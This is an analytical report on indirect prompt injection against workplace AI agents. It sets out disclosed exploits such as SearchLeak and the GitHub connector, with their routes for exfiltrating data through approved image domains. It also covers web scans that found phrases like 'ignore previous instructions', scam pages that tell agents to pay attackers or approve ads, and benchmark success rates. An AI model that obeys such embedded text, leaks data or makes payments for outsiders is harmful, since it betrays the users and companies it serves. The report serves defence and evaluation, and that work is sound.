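Claude Desktop, the application that ran the agent, asks the user by default to approve each tool call. Invariant says many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. It recommends a deterministic control that limits an agent to one repository per session. The agent could then still read the malicious issue but not open the private files. A task that spans two repositories would need a new session for each.

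Invariant saw no bug in the connector's code and concluded that GitHub alone could not fix the problem. Later, in August 2025, GitHub began checking what agents write to public repositories for passwords and similar secrets. In December, it began removing invisible characters and other hidden text from issues before the model reads them. Neither protection would have reliably stopped Invariant's attack, since the instructions were in readable English and the check for secrets does not look for information like salaries.

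GitHub's optional lockdown mode goes further by hiding from the agent any text written by people who lack permission to change the public repository. This would have blocked the malicious issue, but also every genuine bug report from outsiders, which the agent had been asked to read. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that the mode also had a flaw. The software could save a decision about one user's access and apply it to another user, which might let an outsider's text through.

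### SearchLeak: when an employee has to click

SearchLeak, a flaw that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, could be exploited only if an employee opened a link. The attacker sent the link, which led to the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, by email or chat. Part of the link's address normally contains the search terms, but Copilot treated that part as a prompt and carried out the instructions in it as soon as the page opened (Taler, 2026). Because the link pointed to a genuine Microsoft website, software that checks links for suspicious domains was unlikely to block it.

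SearchLeak required a click, so it resembles ordinary phishing more than EchoLeak does. A cautious employee might have noticed the unusually long address. But the click also helped the attacker, because the instructions reached the model as if the employee had typed them. A filter on retrieved emails would not have checked them, and a model trained to prioritize the user's request over outside text would have had no basis for rejecting them.

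Microsoft's software turned any image code in Copilot's answer into harmless plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so by then the browser had already requested the image. The list of approved domains included Bing, whose image search will fetch a picture from any address a user supplies. Bing requested a picture from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen data.

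Taler's demonstration extracted the subject line of an email. Subject lines often contain login codes that are valid for a few minutes. Copilot could search anything the employee could read, including calendars and shared files, so the attacker could ask for a particular item. The sender of an EchoLeak email, by contrast, could get only what was in the prompt.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and found no evidence of malicious use. Varonis had already demonstrated the same technique with Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. When Microsoft addressed that earlier flaw in January 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Five months later, Varonis showed that the technique also worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot,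 despite its extra safeguards.

### What the attacks have in common

In all five cases, the attacker's text came in through a channel the company had left open on purpose, and the system then used an employee's access on the attacker's behalf. The attacker didn't have to steal a password or break through a firewall.

| Flaw | Who could supply the text | Where the data came out |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Anyone who could email an employee | An image request through Microsoft Teams |
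| ForcedLeak | Anyone who could fill in the web form | An image request to an expired, approved domain |
| Now Assist | A user who could open tickets | The same user's own ticket |
| GitHub connector | Anyone who could file a public issue | A public pull request |
| SearchLeak | Anyone who could get an employee to click a link | An image request through Bing |

The routes for sending data out were also approved. Copilot's list of allowed image domains blocked the attacker's server both times, but it included services that would contact that server at anyone's request. A list of approved addresses is therefore only as safe as the least secure service on it, and someone has to check it for expired domains.

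Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak and that such flaws were "endemic" to agents that retrieve text. The repairs give some support to this view, because most of them blocked a particular route for data to leave or filtered particular text, and the model still read outsiders' words alongside confidential data. Lockdown mode and the limit of one repository per session separate outside text from confidential data, but both make the agent less useful. Vendors have good reason to prefer the narrower repairs, since customers buy these products to combine information from inside and outside the company.

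### How far to trust the reports

It is well established that these attack paths existed. A working demonstration proves that a path existed in a particular product at a particular time. Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak and SearchLeak by issuing CVE numbers and fixing the flaws, and Salesforce did much the same by patching ForcedLeak. ServiceNow disputed only whether the behaviour was a defect.

These disclosures don't show how common such flaws are. Researchers publish the attack that worked, and rarely say how many attempts failed or how many products they tested without finding anything. They also set the test conditions. Costello chose which agents to deploy, and Noma wrote both the employee's request and the attacker's text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a 100% success rate for ShadowLeak in repeated controlled tests, but that figure is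 for one finished attack on one product and doesn't show how often a typical attacker would succeed against a typical company.

Severity scores measure what a flaw allows and how easy it is to use, not the number of victims, so they don't fill this gap. They also vary with the scorer. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. SearchLeak was "critical" on Microsoft's own scale, but its CVSS score was 6.5, a medium rating, partly because it needed the click.

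Many of the reports also come from companies that sell a remedy. Aim Labs ends its account of EchoLeak by recommending its own guardrails, and Invariant Labs advertises its scanner. On 19 November 2025, the same month it published Costello's findings, AppOmni (2025) launched a product against attacks on Now Assist. Noma had recently raised $100 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. These commercial interests don't make the demonstrations false, and security companies are the ones with the staff and the motive to look for flaws. But they are a reason to trust the descriptions of how the attacks work more than adjectives such as "endemic".

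Descriptions of a flaw often get stronger as the news spreads. Varonis' *ForcedLeak and the Future of AI Agent Security* (2025) called ForcedLeak "actively exploitable" more than a month after Salesforce had published its fix. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the April form flaws as "incidents", although its source was a security company's research. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* called ReLeak a "campaign", although it was a set of three flaws that researchers had found and Microsoft had patched, with no known attacks. Anyone who counts such reports as breaches will overestimate how often companies have lost data this way.

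"No known exploitation" does not prove that nobody tried. Microsoft's statement is some evidence, because the company runs Copilot on its own servers and can search its records for signs of an attack. No single company holds equivalent records for the GitHub connector, because developers can run it on their own machines with any model. Even good records may not reveal an attack that only changed an answer, such as the biased ranking of seal suppliers.

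## Attacks seen in the wild

Researchers built all of the attacks described above, so these attacks show what is possible but not what criminals do. Most evidence about real attackers comes from public web pages, because anyone can search them for instructions aimed at AI systems.

### Counting injections on public web pages

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Their sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because running a machine-learning detector over so much text would have cost too much. They checked the 27,860 matches partly by hand. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The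 other 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

About one page in 124,000 contained a prompt injection. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections, and another 18% were in material that third parties had posted, such as job adverts. Fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts.

The researchers found more injections through two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. They sorted the injections by purpose, and some fell into more than one category.

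| What the text was for | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | Include a given word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
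| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal the system's standing instructions |

Much of this activity stems from conflict between website owners and the operators of scrapers, programs that copy web content in bulk. Only 157 of the disruptive injections contained commands, such as to delete a database. Another 48 promoted a job candidate. The injection count can also overstate how many people are involved. One template, an instruction for the AI system to send its user to a particular website, appeared 1,262 times on a single host.

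Many of the injections were also old. For most of the pages, Khodayari and colleagues found a copy from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. This pattern is more consistent with standing notices to scrapers than with a recent rise in crime.

For its April 2026 report *AI threats in the wild*, Google scanned several Common Crawl snapshots. It searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage looked out of place, and had people check the results. It found pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, and requests to recommend one business over its competitors. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete all the files on a user's machine. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual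 website owners. Google did not see significant use of the more advanced data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google's most widely repeated figure is a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also did not say whether it had adjusted for differences in the size of its snapshots. The figure suggests growing interest, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely its agent is to encounter a malicious page.

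### From pranks to scams

Security companies describe similar material in more alarming terms. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani analysed ten live pages for the security company Forcepoint and concluded that attackers were actively using the technique as a weapon. Some of the ten are hard to take seriously. One instructs AI systems to write a poem about corn, and another tells them to include the word "cows" in summaries. A third demands a secret API key, a credential that programs use to log in to a service, but also tells the AI system not to reveal "the flag". Players search for flags in hacking competitions, so the page may be part of a puzzle.

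Another page tells AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Sewani takes the exact amount and the step-by-step directions as signs that the author meant it to work. The same page appears in *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, another security company, so adding the two companies' findings together would count it twice. Neither report establishes whether the author meant to steal money or was joking.

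Unit 42 grades severity by what the text instructs an AI system to do, because it can rarely tell whether an attack works. It therefore rates a hidden comment saying "delete your database" as "critical" even if no AI system has ever read it. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of its detections, and requests for irrelevant output made up 28.6%. Unit 42 does not give the total number of detections. Its article begins with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, so even a helpful page can contain instructions for any model that reads it.

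Sewani also found the same wording on several sites and took it as a sign of "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections, but no evidence of coordination. People copy each other's jokes and notices to scrapers, so shared wording is weak evidence of an organised group. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

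A few pages are clearly the work of criminals. Unit 42 found a scam advert for "military glasses" that had a fake discount, invented customer comments and hidden text telling an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The page made 24 such attempts. Some used zero-size or off-screen text, and others used encoded text or several languages. If a filter caught 23 of them, the last might still reach the model. Whoever wrote the page labelled the methods in its code, which makes an accident or a joke unlikely.

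An AI ad reviewer is an internal system because only the advertising platform can start it, but its job is to read what outsiders submit. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack through submitted content had worked against a deployed reviewer.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that used hidden instructions, which the security company Zscaler reported in July 2026. The attackers pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would find them. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. In text hidden from people, the attackers told any agent working on a coding task that it had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, then guided it through paying into their cryptocurrency wallet. The other site impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and instructed agents to treat it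 as the authoritative site.

A coding agent that only employees can start could easily come across the first site while looking up an error message. The agent could lose money only if it also had a payment tool, which few coding agents need.

### Looking for victims

Khodayari and colleagues, Google, Sewani and Unit 42 do not name any organisation that lost money or data because of the pages they found. A scan of web pages is unlikely to identify one, because it detects the attacks on those pages but not the agents that acted on them.

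The fake Python site is a partial exception, because cryptocurrency payments are public. According to SC Media, the attackers' wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. The site also tried to cheat human developers, so even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent sent it. A victim might never notice the loss if, as Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects, the attackers kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

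OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another AI-written entry in its incident monitor, nevertheless lists "financial losses" among the results of the two campaigns. The wallet doesn't support this claim. Zscaler got four of 26 models to make the payment, but only in its own closed test environment. Readers of the entry could easily mistake those test payments for real thefts.

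The evidence for these cases varies in strength. The scam advert and the fake documentation are good evidence that criminals have tried indirect prompt injection, because security companies found the pages and could examine their code. The $5,000 request shows only that someone wrote it. The OECD entry adds nothing to the news reports it summarises, and its claim of losses should not count as evidence without a named victim or a traceable payment.

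Some outsiders have also targeted internal processes for their own benefit. Unit 42 mentions earlier cases of job applicants who put "hire me" instructions in their CVs, and of academic papers with hidden text meant to win favourable reviews. The applicants and authors had ordinary motives and were sending documents the organisations had asked for. Unit 42 treats these cases as low-impact, but an employer that hires the wrong person or a journal that accepts a poor paper may have no reason to suspect the document.

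### What the scans miss

A search for known phrases mostly finds attackers who use them. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 99% of injections contained an instruction for the model to abandon its task, but many of the search phrases were themselves instructions to do that. The search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which was worded like a request to an employee, and an invoice with the line "our old account is closed". Google's finding that attackers are unsophisticated has the same weakness, since its scan also started from well-known phrases.

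Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. Their search could also miss instructions in images, in other languages or in disguised text. A malicious site can show its instructions only to AI agents and give Common Crawl's software a harmless page. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login.

Private inboxes are a larger gap in the public data. A company's email provider may scan its messages for attacks, but outside researchers can't search the inboxes of thousands of companies as they can search the web. Nor can they search support tickets, supplier portals and shared folders this way. Internal agents read these sources most, and no one has published a count of the injections in them.

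Criminals seem interested in these channels. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security company Proofpoint saw criminals discuss and sell tools for indirect prompt injection on closed forums. According to Cybersecurity Dive, sellers asked $150 a month for prompts hidden in emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations. The adverts don't prove that the tools work, and the sellers may be cheating their buyers. But attackers can send emails, PDFs and calendar invitations straight to a chosen company, whereas they have to wait for an agent to find text planted on a web page.

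### Why victims may not know

Even a company that has lost money may not find out why. Suppose an employee at the pump manufacturer approves the assistant's draft payment to the fraudster's account. As in the agencies' purchasing agent scenario, the logs contain only permitted actions. Weeks later, the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, and the manufacturer discovers the false invoice. It records the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, because people fell for false invoices long before AI.

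To establish the cause, an investigator would need to know what was in the assistant's prompt when it drafted the payment. A company that logs only actions doesn't keep the prompt. If the text came from a web page, the page may have changed since. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in ordinary page elements were gone. Even with the invoice, the investigator still has to show that the assistant took the account number from it, and that the employee didn't make the same mistake.

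A company that works out how its AI agent was attacked has little reason to publish what it found. Doing so could embarrass the company, alarm its customers and show other criminals that the method works. Laws may require a company to report a leak of personal data, but a fraudulent payment or a biased ranking of suppliers often involves no such leak.

A rough calculation shows how much these obstacles matter. Suppose injected text has caused losses at 100 companies. Half of them notice the loss, a fifth of those trace it to the text, and a tenth of those publish the cause. The chance that any one case becomes public is then

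½ × ⅕ × ⅒ = 1%

and, if the cases are independent, the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. These fractions are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If each were a half, the chance of hearing nothing would be less than one in 600,000. A lack of known cases is therefore good evidence of safety only if victims usually detect, trace and publish such attacks, and there is little reason to think they do.

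### What the web count means for an internal agent

An agent that read 1,000 random web pages a day would encounter one of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' count about every four months. The injection would most likely be a notice to scrapers or a request for nonsense. The researchers also had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, and the models followed them in 81 of 5,200 runs. This is fairly reassuring for an agent that only reads the open web and has no access to anything valuable.

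But agents read the pages a search returns rather than a random sample, and the attackers in both of Zscaler's campaigns had worked to appear in search results. Injections were also more common on some kinds of site, including job boards and shops, and rarer on the most popular websites. An agent that compares prices from little-known suppliers may therefore encounter injections at a higher rate than average.

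The web count is almost no guide to how often an agent that reads a company's mail will meet an injection. That depends on how many people want to deceive that particular company and think an AI system will read their message. For the pump manufacturer, one competent fraudster with the accounts department's address matters more than thousands of web pages containing requests for random numbers.

Serious attacks may also have been rare so far because attackers haven't found them worthwhile. Google's explanation is that these attacks used to be difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. Google expects more attacks, and more sophisticated ones, as agents become more capable and criminals use AI to automate their own work. An accounts assistant that gets better at preparing payments also becomes more useful to a fraudster who hijacks it.

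## Tests of models: how often injected text works

Records of real attacks can't show how often agents follow malicious text, because nobody counts the times an agent reads it without following it. In a controlled test, researchers plant the text themselves and count both outcomes. They then calculate an **attack success rate**, which is either the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal or the share of test scenarios in which at least one of a stated number of attempts succeeds.

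### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, collected such attacks in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios combined an ordinary task with one place where an outsider could plausibly write text. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and tries to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

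In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer showed any sign of the attack. A user who read only that answer would have seen a normal list of urgent emails.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include drafts that participants tried but never submitted for judging. About 13% of the 67,634 submitted attacks succeeded.

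Participants saw the conversation, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could watch how the models responded. A fraudster rarely has these advantages. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, and say the results don't measure how often real attacks happen.

Gray Swan and its partners later built a fixed benchmark from 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models. Developers can run it on each new model and publish the result in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but it tested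 competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. This difference shouldn't have favoured Claude.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Opus 5, where p is 0.002 and n is 15, the formula gives about 3.0%, but Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the whole gap, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the formula gives 38% and the measured figure is 20.0%.

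The formula's estimate is too high because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. An attacker who has failed 14 times is probably facing a hard scenario, so the 15th attempt is less likely to succeed than the first. Suppose attacks never worked in 27 of the 28 scenarios and worked 5.6% of the time in the other. A single attempt would succeed 0.2% of the time on average. Within 15 attempts, the attacker would succeed 58% of the time in the one vulnerable scenario and never in the rest, for an average of 2.1%.

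Anthropic's test of computer use, in which the model operates a graphical interface directly, had a result much like that invented example. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the successes would have been spread across about nine of them.

This matters because a company's agent often does the same job every day. An average over 28 scenarios makes the pump manufacturer's risk look much too small if the accounts assistant's model is especially vulnerable to injected text when processing invoices, and too large if the model is especially resistant.

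Attack success rates against an older model also flattened over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) cites the International AI Safety Report's figure of about 50% within ten attempts, so the best models have improved a great deal in a year.

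A small rate can still produce successes if an attacker writes to enough people. Suppose a fraudster emails 1,000 employees whose assistants all run on Opus 5, and each email has the benchmark's 0.2% chance of working. On average, two will work, whether or not the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one works is about 86% if the attempts are independent, but much lower if the emails and the assistants are nearly identical, because the attempts then tend to succeed or fail together. In that case, an email that works on one assistant may work on hundreds. Varying the wording brings the chance of at least one success closer to 86%.

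An attacker also may not have to send every copy of an injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes injections that OpenAI's red team, the staff who attack its systems to find flaws, discovered in simulated environments. These injections made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and copy the malicious text into its email replies, files and chat posts, where other agents could read it.

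For a smaller company, the choice of model can matter more than the number of employees. If the pump manufacturer received 40 malicious invoices a year, the formula gives about an 8% chance of at least one attack succeeding at Opus 5's rate and 72% at GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both figures are probably too high for an ordinary fraudster, who, unlike the competitors, can't see the assistant's prompt.

### Hosting an open-weight model to keep data inside

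In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares current models on prompt injection and other risks. iAfrica reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models did almost as well. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

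Nemotron and Kimi are **open-weight models**, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run the models on their own computers. Some companies choose such a model for confidentiality, because the contracts and emails in its prompts never go to an outside AI provider that could lose them, study them or hand them over to a court.

A company that replaces Gemini 4 Argon with Nemotron keeps its data from Google, but the new model still reads the company's mailbox, including invoices from outsiders. The tracker's attackers hijacked Nemotron about 40 times as often as Gemini 4 Argon. If the agent can also send email, the switch may have increased the risk of the leak the company wanted to prevent.

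A company that hosts its own model also has to provide its own protection. In many of its products, Anthropic runs software that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and a downloaded model doesn't come with that software. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that companies that host their own models therefore need to know how a model behaves by default. They also have to install better versions themselves, whereas a provider can update its service for everyone.

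Attackers can download the model too, and test attacks on it as often as they like without leaving a trace in anyone's logs. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, that had not worked on any closed model. They shared the attacks on closed models only with the developers concerned and with government institutes in the UK and the US. The published attacks help researchers who want to defend open-weight models, but they also give fraudsters a starting point.

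Self-hosting can still be reasonable for a model that reads only approved safety manuals. It will rarely encounter an attacker's text, so confidentiality may matter more than resistance to injection. Self-hosting is much harder to justify for an agent that reads the accounts mailbox.

### Direct attacks and indirect ones

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes separate tests of direct and indirect prompt injection. In both sets of tests, the attacker is GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained to write injections, and it controls only one message.

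About 0.05% of the direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, a rate roughly 75 times as high. They succeeded 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smaller models in the same family.

Both rates were lower for the next generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, so 0.01% and 0.21% succeeded. Cross gives lower indirect resistance for two other GPT-6 models, 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna, but took these figures from another site's analysis of OpenAI's report. If they are right, indirect attacks succeed about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra, and 20 times as often against Luna.

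The gap between direct and indirect rates doesn't measure the effect of the channel alone, because the two test sets contain different tasks and attacker goals. The indirect scenarios may be harder to defend. A clean comparison would test the same instruction once in a user's message and once in an email the agent reads.

However, models may find injected text harder to resist than a user's direct request. An agent can refuse a user's request to ignore the developer's rules and still do its job, but it can't ignore an invoice that it has to process. It has to use the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, and reject one sentence about a new bank account. If this is harder for models, a ban on customer-facing use blocks customers' direct requests but leaves agents exposed to injected text, which they resist less well.

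In the direct tests, GPT-Red had only one message, but a public chatbot allows repeated tries. A rate of 0.05% may therefore understate the risk from a patient attacker.

### Tests built on office work

*FrontierBreach* comes closer to what an internal agent does. Its creator, PromptArmor, the security company that analysed Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak, took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor then added malicious content modelled on attacks its researchers had found in real products. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating company systems.

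Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the first 21 models. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of any model, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, though the margins of error are too wide to show which of the two is lower. GPT-6 Astra was third at 7.6%. Claude Opus 5 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 were both at 10.0%, and xAI's Grok 4.5 was at 91.4%.

A newer version of a model isn't always safer. Injected text worked 31.4% of the time on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 50.0% of the time on its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a difference larger than the margins of error. A company that switches to a newer model for better office work could make its agent easier to hijack without noticing.

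University researchers have also tested agents on long tasks, though mostly with older models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 technical tasks, such as fixing errors and installing software, with malicious instructions hidden in files, file names and program output. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, and from 3.2% to 41.9% of the time for individual models. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test were only slightly more resistant, so a company can't judge an agent's resistance by how capable it seems. Warnings in the standing instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% in a set of especially vulnerable cases, but made some models worse at their tasks.

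A 2025 study from Augsburg tested an agent with access to internal documents and web search, a setup even closer to the accounts assistant. It made 1,068 attempts against each model. Companies can now choose newer models, but few of the newer tests combine private documents and outside text so simply.

Results for the same model vary enormously from test to test. GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example because so many people have tested it.

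| Test | What the percentage counts | Success against GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known attacks through connected apps | Single attacks | 0.0% |
| OpenAI, direct attacks by GPT-Red | Single attacks | 0.05% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | One attempt | 3.1% |
| OpenAI, indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Single attacks | 3.77% |
| OpenAI, known attacks through search and other tools | Single attacks | 9.0% |
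| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | Within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| FrontierBreach | Test cases | 33.3% |

A percentage is of little use without the number of attempts, the kind of task and the safeguards that were switched on. A salesperson could truthfully say either that the model resists every attack in the first test or that it fails a third of the time. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in June 2026, the four companies were using different tests, so a buyer couldn't directly compare their results.

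### The case for relying on the model

Developers have made models much harder to hijack, and some people think this could make prompt injection a manageable problem. Employees fall for fake invoices too, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement. An attacker who fails 499 times out of 500 might also decide the attack isn't worth the effort.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how part of this improvement came about. In each round of training, the GPT-Red model controls something an outsider could write, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and tries to make a defending model do something harmful. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one if it resists and also finishes its original task, so the defender can't get the reward by ignoring every document. As the defenders get better, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's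 attacks to train GPT-5.6.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a kind of attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss in the model's other abilities and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests. This matters because a company would soon stop using a safe agent that couldn't do its job.

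Anthropic reports similar progress in its browser tests, where professional attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without added safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. With Anthropic's auto mode on, none succeeded against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggests from this that the biggest security flaw of AI agents might be close to solved, at least in the browser.

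### Why the low rates may not hold

Opus 5 had zero successful attacks with auto mode on. Auto mode combines software that inspects incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and an attack has to get past both. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. A company that connects Opus 5 to its own mailbox with its own software may not have these protections, so it should expect results closer to 11 than to zero.

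Even if none of n independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios, that is 2.3%, assuming they are a fair sample of what the agent will encounter. They may not be a fair sample for the pump manufacturer, which wants its assistant to read invoices rather than browse the web.

A good result in one setting does not necessarily carry over to another. Claude Mythos 5 looked nearly as robust as Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, where only 2.6% of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts. But in the browser test, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against it when it ran without safeguards.

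Attackers also improve, and test results depend on how skilled they are. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 against human attackers and GPT-Red, a model trained to attack, in a copy of Gray Swan's competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, but other groups could train something similar, and criminals wouldn't publish their results.

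An attacker can also practise on a simulation of a system it can't see into. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red developed its attack on a simulation, then used it on the real agent. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

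Models get better at resisting a fixed set of attacks over time, as developers train them on similar ones. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and it warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. The attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts was 20.0% on the set of 1,130 attacks and 27.0% on the set of 1,810 that OpenAI used later, which included attacks from a newer round. The sets differ in more than age, but the higher rate on the later set is consistent with newer attacks working better.

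Training against one attacker may also prepare a model best for that attacker. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed its hardest direct test a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. On Gray Swan's indirect benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, barely better than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Astra did much better than Sol on the newer set, at 8.5% against 27.0%, so the gains reach attacks from outside OpenAI, though they still look smaller there. The success rate within 15 attempts can be at most 15 times the average rate for one attempt, so Astra's average single-attempt rate on that set must be at least 0.57%, nearly three times the 0.21% in OpenAI's own test.

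Almost everyone who publishes these figures has a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to look safe, while PromptArmor sells protection and benefits if the models look unsafe. PromptArmor calls FrontierBreach the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.5% success rate for attacks on the same model. The claim may have been true when PromptArmor wrote it.

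Gray Swan is more independent of any one developer, but it advertises its close work with the leading AI companies, and Anthropic uses its automated attacker. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. In its favour, Gray Swan ranked an Nvidia model last for prompt injection even though it developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia.

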